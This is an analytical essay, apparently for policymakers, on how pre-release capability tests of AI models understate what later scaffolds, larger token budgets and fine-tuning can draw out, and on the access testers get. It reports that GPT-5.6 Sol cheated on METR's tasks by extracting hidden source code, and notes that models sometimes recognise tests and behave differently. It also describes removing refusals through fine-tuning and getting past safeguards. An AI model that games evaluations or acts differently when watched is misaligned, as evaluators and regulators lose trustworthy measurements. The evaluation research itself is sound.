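Each figure applies only to particular tasks. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain above 20 on factual and mathematical questions but no significant gain in translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the compute when people judged how well it followed them, but it produced no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

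Davidson and colleagues trust the individual figures much less than the overall pattern. Researchers who publish a new technique may choose benchmarks on which it does well, and they are more likely to include a comparison with a bigger model if the smaller one does better. A ratio can also be high because extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark, which makes a small improvement look enormous. One of their calculations gave a ratio of 1.2 million, for a model that was fine-tuned on scientific papers and took a majority vote among its own answers. They say that some of these estimates seem implausible.

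The measure is often undefined for agents. If a bare language model cannot use a web browser, no amount of training compute will raise its score to the agent's, so *C′* does not exist. This is a serious gap because tests for dangerous abilities now mostly use agents.

A regulator also can't estimate the combined effect of several enhancements by multiplying their individual gains. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns when people apply several enhancements to one task, though they had little data on this. AlphaCode's developers added six enhancements in sequence to a model with about a billion parameters, built for programming contests. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but two of the six enhancements accounted for all of the net gain, and three lowered the score slightly.

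These measurements cover models from 2020 to 2023, so the numbers should not go into a law written today. Developers now train models to reason step by step, for example, so a tester can no longer get the full gain by adding that technique. The 2023 work does show that small amounts of compute, used well after the main training run, could bring improvements that would otherwise have needed a much larger run.

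### One model under two harnesses

A striking recent comparison kept the model fixed and changed only the software around it. ARC Prize, a non-profit, publishes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with humans.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September 2026 scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarises long histories.

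| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly affected the score with the adapter, but changed it by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, where low effort did worse than none. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Astra used about half as many tokens with the adapter on the games it solved under both harnesses.

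Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW had also printed. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Of the 92 points between the two headline figures, about 55 are the difference between the two models on the same harness, and the other 37 are the difference between Astra's scores on two harnesses.

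ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness minimal so that it can compare companies fairly, and it now reports scores from both harnesses. But a regulator who wants to know what customers can do with a model needs something close to the adapter, because customers will use the features that the developer supplies.

OpenAI had already found the same effect in the older model when its staff looked into Sol's poor results in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.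 OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra point the same way.

Both results are evidence of capability that testing missed. The two settings were already standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so anyone testing Sol for dangerous abilities could have switched them on.

Other experiments suggest that such a large effect is unusual and that scaffolds help unevenly. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compares scaffolds in a controlled experiment on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The effects differed between models and reversed between levels of difficulty. One scaffold helped both Anthropic's small Haiku model and its large Opus model, but not two leading models from other companies. Among Anthropic's models, the scaffold's effect on the harder questions grew with the model's capability, so testers can't assume that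 the choice of scaffold will matter less as models improve.

A model can also make its own scaffold worse. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), each model read the records of 60 runs from five fields, decided which failures the scaffold had caused, and edited the scaffold's code. The stronger model in each family gained more. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker ones, finished 9.23 points below its starting score. Its runs had grown longer because the summaries were deleting information it needed, but Luna attributed the extra length to repeated useless attempts and cut the history further.

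### What larger budgets bring

Token budgets are easier to study than scaffolds because a tester can raise them in steps and plot the result. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than published evaluations usually allow. They used one simple scaffold and ran every task ten times, five of them with feedback on whether an answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to theirs.

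| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
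| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large average gains vary between models by almost as much as the averages themselves, and the FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems. The software engineering gains are small because testers already use large budgets there. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, giving models over 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

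The scoring was generous because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right, even if it later changed its answer. That suits hacking, where the attacker can see when an attack has worked, but it would overstate how well a model could advise someone who can act only once.

Cyber tasks showed the most room for growth. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. For the strongest models, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the length of the tasks they complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14 hours.

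In mathematics, AI models have been tested on real research problems, and the costs are public. In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, each of which would merit a paper in a leading journal if a human solved it. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other models solved none.

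Epoch then ran the same version of Astra again with larger budgets and varied scaffolds. The number of problems that Astra had solved at least once rose from two to five, while total spending rose from about $20,000 to more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five on every attempt and two others on only one attempt in three. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

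A billing mistake shows how much the official score depends on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged each attempt at the lower rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. In that run Astra disproved a 1931 conjecture of Erdős's at a true cost of $405. After correcting the prices, Adamczewski and Bloom struck out the result because it was over the limit, so the official score is two instead of three.

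Better software probably contributed less. Epoch's scaffold included a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and let a model delegate work to copies of itself, but neither feature had given better results than a basic agent on an earlier set of open conjectures.

Ord's rule of thumb for converting inference compute into training compute uses an exponent of 0.7, which is close to what an older AlphaCode result implies. With 1,000 times as many attempts per problem, a small version of AlphaCode beat one trained with about 100 times as much compute. The exponent in this case was therefore at least 0.67 (log 100 divided by log 1,000). But programming contests are a favourable case for repeated attempts, because a system can discard many wrong answers by running them.

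### Few studies measure later gain

None of these experiments shows how outdated a thorough tester's result would become. Measuring that requires recording the best score available at release, then testing the same weights months later with whatever tools have appeared since. There seem to be hardly any such studies, and none that follows a set of recent frontier models on dangerous tasks.

One of Davidson and colleagues' cases is LATS, a scaffold published in 2023 that has a model explore many possible sequences of actions and learn from the ones that fail. With LATS, GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of short programming problems, even though GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much compute to train. This looks like a real gain after release, since LATS did not exist when GPT-3.5 came out. But LATS used about 80 times the usual inference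 compute, and nobody had tested GPT-3.5 at release with a comparable amount, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new idea and how much from the extra compute.

OpenAI's products already used the settings that raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, so that rise isn't a later gain. Astra's solutions to five Erdős problems aren't one either, because Epoch got them mostly by spending more money within a few weeks. In late October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions from any source, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The new solutions came from outside Epoch's runs, so the list cannot show whether the version of Astra that Epoch tested had improved at such problems.

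Indirect evidence suggests that older models may gain less from new methods than newer models do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues ran, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than the later ones did. The joint tests by AISI and Irregular also found smaller gains in older models. If this holds more widely, the techniques of 2027 will improve a 2026 model less than they improve its developer's next models, and a regulator who used the whole difference between generations as the margin would set it larger than needed. However, GPT-3.5 with LATS caught up with a newer generation on at least one task.

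Small measured gains also need careful controls. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested Gemma 4 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, with an automated loop that improved the harness over ten rounds. The score appeared to rise from 0.330 to 0.386, but the measurements came from different machines over several days. When the researchers reran the original and final harnesses on one machine in one night, the gain was 0.019 on the tasks used for development and 0.012 on tasks kept aside, both within the noise. Because of a bug, several of the accepted edits had never run. Fine-tuning the model and then adding the improved harness produced no further gain. A team that compared this year's score with last year's, without rerunning last year's set-up on the same day, could easily report a gain that hadn't happened.

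A good study would also have to stop the agent from looking up the answers, because an agent with a web browser can find solutions published after training even if its weights are fixed. Epoch's method would suit this purpose, because its agents have no internet access and their library of papers stops at 2022.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes half of the design. A tester would hold the model fixed and evaluate it first with no tools, then with the ability to run tests, then with search, and finally with the ability to write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. This would show how much each step adds. Repeating the evaluation every six months on the same weights would supply the other half, and a government institute that keeps access to released models could do this fairly cheaply.

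### Trends and jumps

A margin has to be based on a forecast, and results change most regularly with the token budget. Given the logarithmic pattern in AISI's cyber tests, two or three measurements at low budgets should give some idea of the result at a higher one. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI also found that the minimum number of tokens used in a successful run rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that a model cannot carry out a week-long attack.

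These regularities are averages over many tasks. AISI attributes the smooth curve to many separate steps, as each larger budget brings another group of tasks within reach. A regulator worried about one task, such as the full network takeover in The Last Ones, may still see only failures and then a sudden success.

Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of their work and could not recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. A margin based on the earlier results would have been much too narrow for the models released that winter.

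Forecasts of frontier capabilities are similarly limited. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicts agents' scores from a model's release date, since companies no longer publish training compute for most leading models. The method assumes a simple scaffold and a limit of 2 million tokens. Even a perfect forecast of what next year's model can do would not show how much this year's model will gain after release.

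The test budget also affects forecasts of new models, as AISI's cyber trend shows. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of tasks that leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models of the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, which would shorten a doubling time of around 4.7 months to about three. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend even at the smaller budget. In its report on the pace of cyber progress, AISI could not tell whether they were isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

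Extrapolation can also overestimate gains. In April AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving on AISI's cyber ranges beyond the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint's average progress on The Last Ones levelled off before that limit, at a high score but short of the maximum. Because the weights had changed, this doesn't refute AISI's expectation, but it is a reason not to extend a curve far past the last measurement. AISI lists predicting high-budget results from low-budget runs as an open question.

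Scaffolds show no comparable trend. Two settings tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, while ten rounds of automated improvement did next to nothing for Gemma, and nobody could have predicted either result from a trend curve. *Audit the Scaffold* offers a possible explanation. A loop that only samples more answers from a model has a ceiling, because it can only find what the model could already produce, whereas a loop that writes its own tools may keep reaching new kinds of answer. If so, a plateau under one scaffold is little help in predicting results under the next. This is still a hypothesis, and the proposed test is the series of steps described above.

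In 2023, Davidson and colleagues observed that larger models often gained more from enhancements and predicted that this would continue, which has held up fairly well. Newer models make better use of large budgets, and stronger ones improve their own scaffolds more. There are exceptions, though. Differences on GAIA were tied more to the company than to the model's strength, and AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

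The evidence so far would let a regulator forecast the effect of a larger budget on one kind of task, over a modest range and for a model that someone has already measured at several budgets. It wouldn't support a forecast of how much the next scaffold will add. Because there is no good record from which to estimate that gain, the sensible size of a margin for new scaffolds depends on how bad a large gain would be and how quickly someone could respond.

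### From benchmark scores to harmful work

In mathematics, a better benchmark score can itself be the useful result, because a verified proof of an open problem is new mathematics. Hacking benchmarks are fairly close to real use, since an agent that takes over a simulated network uses the skills it would need on a real one, although real networks have defenders. Benchmarks related to biological weapons are much further from real use, because a model can only advise the person who does the laboratory work, and that person may lack the skill to follow the advice.

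AISI thinks that extra compute may help less where feedback is missing, delayed or noisy, and laboratory biology has all three problems. A cell culture can take days to fail, and the failure may not show which step went wrong. The flat results on HealthBench are consistent with this, although answering a doctor's question is very different from growing a virus.

The best direct evidence is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices used either mid-2025 language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5% of the people with a language model completed the core of the process, compared with about 7% of those without one. The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

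This is good evidence that high scores on written biology tests did not translate into a large advantage in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence that there was no advantage at all. The success rates of 5% and 7% represent only four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The trial's pooled estimate was that a model raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the model lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

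The trial also did not directly measure gains after release. It tested models as people could use them in the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of 2026. A repeat could include a third group using the original models with the best scaffolds built since, which would measure later gains on the kind of work that worries regulators. Such a trial would take months and require a laboratory, so a regulator could not ask for one before every release. It would also still test only novices, and a trained biologist might gain much more from the same scaffolds.

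## How much of the gap testers can close before release

The largest gains measured so far mostly came from settings and budgets that were already available when the model was tested. How much a regulator could achieve by demanding better tests depends on how much of the total gap comes from such settings and budgets.

Let *T* be the score a tester reports, *K* the score that the best techniques of the day would have produced, and *F* the best score anyone later gets from the same model. Then

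*F* − *T* = (*K* − *T*) + (*F* − *K*).

Testers can shrink the first difference on the right, missed capability, but not the second, later gain. For Sol on ARC-AGI-3's public games, *T* was 13.3% and *K* was at least 38.3%, so the official test missed at least 25 points. Nobody has published an *F* for Sol or for most other models, so we can't say what share of the shortfall testers could close. But we can describe what testers need to get close to *K* and how often they have had it.

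### What a thorough test needs

A tester first needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A model trained to decline dangerous requests will fail a test made up of such requests, so a low score may reflect refusal rather than inability. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, trained to answer everything, and can switch off any separate software that blocks requests.

Some fine-tuning also helps, because a model may have a skill that it doesn't use reliably in an unfamiliar setting. Testers have to keep the practice tasks separate from the test tasks, or they will measure memorization instead of skill. Wei and colleagues showed that training on a few dozen successful hacking attempts can be enough, but an outsider can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer allows it.

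Improving the scaffold takes more labour. Skilled staff must read the records of failed runs and work out whether the model lacked the ability, the software hindered it, or the task was faulty. They then fix what they can and run the test again. The median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours, so a team that studies each run before starting the next can complete roughly one round of improvement a day.

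Large token budgets cost less than one might expect, but they take time if the developer limits how fast testers can use the model. A test with *n* tasks, *k* attempts at each, *B* tokens per attempt and a limit of *r* tokens a minute lasts at least

*n* · *k* · *B* / *r* minutes.

A test with 100 tasks, ten attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt would use 50 billion tokens. At 10 million tokens a minute, the highest limit in the Anthropic documentation that Ansari collected, it would take about three and a half days. If three teams shared the limit equally, each would need more than ten days to run the test. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, the test would cost around $10,000.

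Good test tasks can cost far more than the tokens used to run them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the model evaluation company EquiStamp, said his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million.

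### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report how each model performs with its safeguards off and on. Tests with the safeguards off estimate what an attacker could do after getting around them with a cleverly worded prompt, by fine-tuning the model or by stealing its weights, while tests with them on estimate what an attacker could get from the product as sold.

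Testing only whether a model refuses dangerous requests can mislead. A model that refuses them all looks safe until someone finds a way past the refusals. If a model agrees to them all, it may still be harmless because it doesn't know enough to help, but its developer learns that the same safeguards would fail on a more capable successor.

Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. Models almost never refuse these questions. The researchers then had a model rewrite them as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and counted how often each model complied.

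| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Complied with open requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A shorter account, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), applies limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which it calls purely illustrative. GPT-4o exceeds both. o1 exceeds only the knowledge limit, so its developer might reasonably offer it through an interface but should not share the weights. A test of knowledge alone would have put the two models in the same class. The study used 39 requests and a quiz as a proxy for real ability, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence of how dangerous the four models were.

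One of their side experiments is more relevant to elicitation. They fine-tuned open-weight Llama 3 models to stop refusing, and the models kept their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Testers can use a helpful-only version to measure a model's abilities only if removing the refusals leaves those abilities intact, which it did here, at least for factual knowledge.

Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what companies published in early 2025. OpenAI reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version refused, and it published no results with safeguards on. Google reported only results with safeguards on, although its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on unrestricted data, which could remove those safeguards. Meta published one vague sentence about Llama 3.1's weapons tests,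 and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model. Outside testers, including METR and AISI, had mostly tested versions with safeguards on.

Those models are now old, and outside testers have since had better access. For its June 2026 evaluation of Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold. AISI ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off.

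Testing a model's safeguards is useful even when other tests show that the model cannot do harm without them. Bowen and colleagues argue that the safeguard results help the developer prepare for its next model. A stronger reason, which they don't give, is that someone may later make the current model capable of harm, and its safeguards would then be the only protection left.

The other objection is that keeping a helpful-only copy is dangerous, since anyone who stole it would have no refusals to overcome. Bowen and colleagues think strict access rules can handle this. They want developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies and to let those bodies run their own tests on the versions without safeguards.

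### Why testers need a head start

Even with the safeguards off, a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because no team can try every prompt and scaffold. The public will also put far more effort into a popular model in its first month than any test team could before release.

A tester can therefore treat the best score as an estimate of the model's ceiling only if the tester has advantages that later users will lack. A few people who don't have to work around the safeguards, can fine-tune the model and know what the developer knows about using it well might get further in two weeks than outsiders would in a year. Without those advantages, a tester is in the same position as any other early user.

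This is a good argument, but its strength depends on who the later users are. People who download an open-weight model can remove its refusals and fine-tune it too, and they have unlimited time, so testers have almost no head start over them. Testers do have a head start with a closed model, though they would lose it if someone stole the weights.

The head start also covers existing techniques better than future ones. For some tasks, fine-tuning a model now might bring out as much capability as a better scaffold would next year, but that is an assumption. Checking it would take a long follow-up study, which hardly anyone has done.

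### One model measured several ways

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unusually informative because it gives several results for the same model. METR estimates how long a software task can be, measured in skilled human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

| How METR measured | Estimated time horizon |
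|---|---|
| METR's own scaffold, cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 h |
| METR's scaffold, seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| METR's scaffold, cheating counted as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both of the last two changes | About 5 h 15 min |

The choice of scaffold made the largest difference. A tester who had relied on Codex, OpenAI's own product, would have reported less than half of the ability METR found, though this comparison is rough because Codex and the other scaffold did not run on exactly the same tasks. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, OpenAI's own features raised the scores. Testers evidently need to try more than one scaffold, including some that the developer did not recommend.

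A larger token budget mattered less. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. The other changes in the table concern how to score the runs, and each result falls within the main estimate's uncertainty range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Besides its own testing, METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had shared all techniques and internal tools known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI confirmed this, but METR could not verify the answer. A mandate could require developers to make this statement formally, with penalties if it is false. This would reduce missed capability with little effort, because the developer usually knows the model's best settings before anyone else does.

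METR also estimated an upper limit on time horizons without any further elicitation. It extrapolated the growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models, assuming that the company might have had a similar model 60 days before release. Its pessimistic forecast was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it believed that most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours, which it considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The limit was for new models, but it would also have applied to a better scaffold for the old one if the scaffold added less than about six months of ordinary progress.

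The evaluation of Sol shows how hard it is to check such a forecast. On a revised set of tasks, METR's standard method gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Sol had cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the answer. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 when it counted them as successes. Sol is therefore under the forecast ceiling by the standard method and far above it by the other two, and METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. METR already had access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning, so more access of that kind would not have solved the problem, and it needed longer tasks that a model could not cheat on.

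Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that this weakens the conclusions a safety evaluation can support.

### What outside testers have had

In July 2026 Axios reported that some testers were getting "just days instead of weeks" with models before release. The claim comes from testers who spoke to Axios, which named neither them nor the models. It is credible, but it would take other evidence to tell how common the problem is.

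*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, gathers the published figures up to April 2026, mostly from developers' own reports. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The list includes the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats.

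| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
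| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures support the claim that testers now get days more strongly than the claim that they used to get weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell to three working days, but METR had only about a week with two models in early 2025. Many developers disclosed no duration, and their testing periods may have been longer or shorter. The EU's code of practice considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Only GPT-5 comes near that, since METR first had access four weeks before its release.

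The number of days of access also overstates the time available for testing. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and another on the 7th. On the 11th it learned that the second version was final, and on the 12th that a bug might have distorted the results, so it should ideally run the tests again. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. METR therefore had a version that worked properly for only a few days of a two-week evaluation. OpenAI probably did nothing unusual, as developers often make changes until shortly before a launch.

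Axios' testers also complained about speed. Researchers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model, so they reach their usage cap before they can finish a large evaluation. This limit is *r* in the calculation above, and a developer could raise it at little cost.

Safeguards can be the last part of a model to be ready. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version of GPT-5.5 blocked every verified serious method of getting around its cyber safeguards. But AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account for half of what Bowen and colleagues want reported.

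Access before release has mostly been voluntary, as Apollo Research (2026) points out. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the launch. It gave no formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken significant time to develop. Apollo was probably right not to give one, but Anthropic could still release the model.

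Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to criticise it. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and he blames this dependence for the short windows and limited access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens. OpenAI had the right to review both METR reports discussed here. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. The three without company involvement all concern Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

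A testing mandate could fix much of this by guaranteeing testers a minimum period, adequate usage limits and a version without safeguards. It could also let them start earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, though it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Early access gives testers time to build tasks and scaffolds that suit the model, but they would still have to repeat the main tests on the final version because its weights will have changed.

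### What a 30-day review could settle

The 30 days in the June executive order include about 21 working days, slightly more than the EU's code recommends and seven times what AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6. That is enough for a serious evaluation if the reviewers get the final version on the first day, can remove its safeguards, and have a high usage limit. If the developer is still changing the model in the third week, the reviewers have much less time.

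With good access, the reviewers could find out whether the model can carry out a particular attack with current techniques. They could run the same tasks at several token budgets to see whether the score was still rising at the largest one, and they could try three or four scaffolds and repair the better ones over about 20 rounds. They could also spend several weeks attacking the finished product's safeguards to see whether a skilled team gets through them quickly. Hacking suits this timetable particularly well because a computer can check each success immediately.

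Thirty days would not be enough to show that the model cannot do something. If its score stopped rising, the reviewers would know only that the scaffolds they had tried could not raise it further. They also couldn't measure how much the model helps a novice in a laboratory, because such a trial takes months. If the developer retrained the model afterwards, their findings would no longer describe it.

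When OpenAI released Sol in June to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, it said there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A competent 30-day review would have had time to find the two settings that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but it could not have tested tools that people built later.

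## When a test result still tells a regulator something

The pattern of gains after release determines whether a test score is still useful once later tools push the model past it, and whether a margin can make up the difference.

### Three invented models

Imagine a single scale of dangerous ability. Let *S* be a model's score at the test, *T* the danger threshold, and *G* the factor by which later work multiplies the model's ability. The model becomes dangerous if

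*S* × *G* > *T*.

A regulator who keeps a margin *M* allows a release only if *S* ≤ *T* / *M*.

In an invented example, the threshold is 100 and three models score 10, 30 and 60. Each model's gain, *G*, has a 50% chance of being 2, a 40% chance of being 5, and a 10% chance of being 20.

| Score at the test | Ability if *G* = 2 | Ability if *G* = 5 | Ability if *G* = 20 | Chance of passing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
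| 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 10% |
| 30 | 60 | 150 | 600 | 50% |
| 60 | 120 | 300 | 1,200 | 100% |

Every model ends up at least twice as capable as its test showed, but the scores still rank the models correctly and imply very different risks. In general, the risk is the chance that *G* exceeds *T* / *S*, the factor by which the score must grow to reach the threshold. A test is useful as long as that chance differs between models.

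Now suppose that *G* is 20 for every model. The test understates each one by a factor of 20, but it is still a perfect guide because the regulator can set the threshold at 5. Understatement does no harm if it is the same for every model and the regulator knows its size.

### What a margin costs

With a fivefold margin, the regulator allows scores up to 20. Only the model scoring 10 passes, and it carries a 10% risk. The regulator holds back the model scoring 30, although it had a 50% chance of staying safe. With a twentyfold margin, the limit is 5 and none of the three models passes.

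To see the trade-off more clearly, suppose there are ten models at each score, with the same chances as before. On average, 16 of the 30 will become dangerous and 14 will not.

| Margin | Highest score allowed | Models released | Released models that become dangerous | Harmless models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 16 | 0 |
| Twofold | 50 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Fivefold | 20 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
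| Twentyfold | 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Here, a twofold margin stops only models that would have become dangerous. Widening it to fivefold stops another five dangerous models and five harmless ones. Widening it again to twentyfold stops the last dangerous model and another nine harmless ones.

Where to stop depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *D* be the harm from releasing a model that becomes dangerous, *C* the cost of holding back a harmless one, and *p* the chance that the model becomes dangerous. Holding it back is the better choice if

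*p* · *D* > (1 − *p*) · *C*.

Blocking a model with a 10% risk is justified only if *D* is more than nine times *C*. A regulator worried about slightly better phishing emails might well let the model through, while one worried about an engineered virus would not. The margin should therefore differ between hazards, even if the forecast of later gains is the same for all of them. A law that set one multiple for every hazard would set it wrongly for some.

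False alarms also do harm that the table leaves out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate a model's safeguards, warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and needlessly burdening companies. If a regulator keeps stopping models that turn out to be harmless, developers and legislators may stop believing the warnings. The paper describes its estimate of how much an AI model helps attackers as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It argues that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none, and the same argument applies to the invented numbers here.

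Testing again can replace part of the margin. If a re-test or a withdrawal always comes before *G* passes 5, the model scoring 10 never exceeds 50, and its risk falls from 10% to zero. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's framework, which lets the company either run its early-warning tests more often or adjust the score that triggers an alert if progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small.

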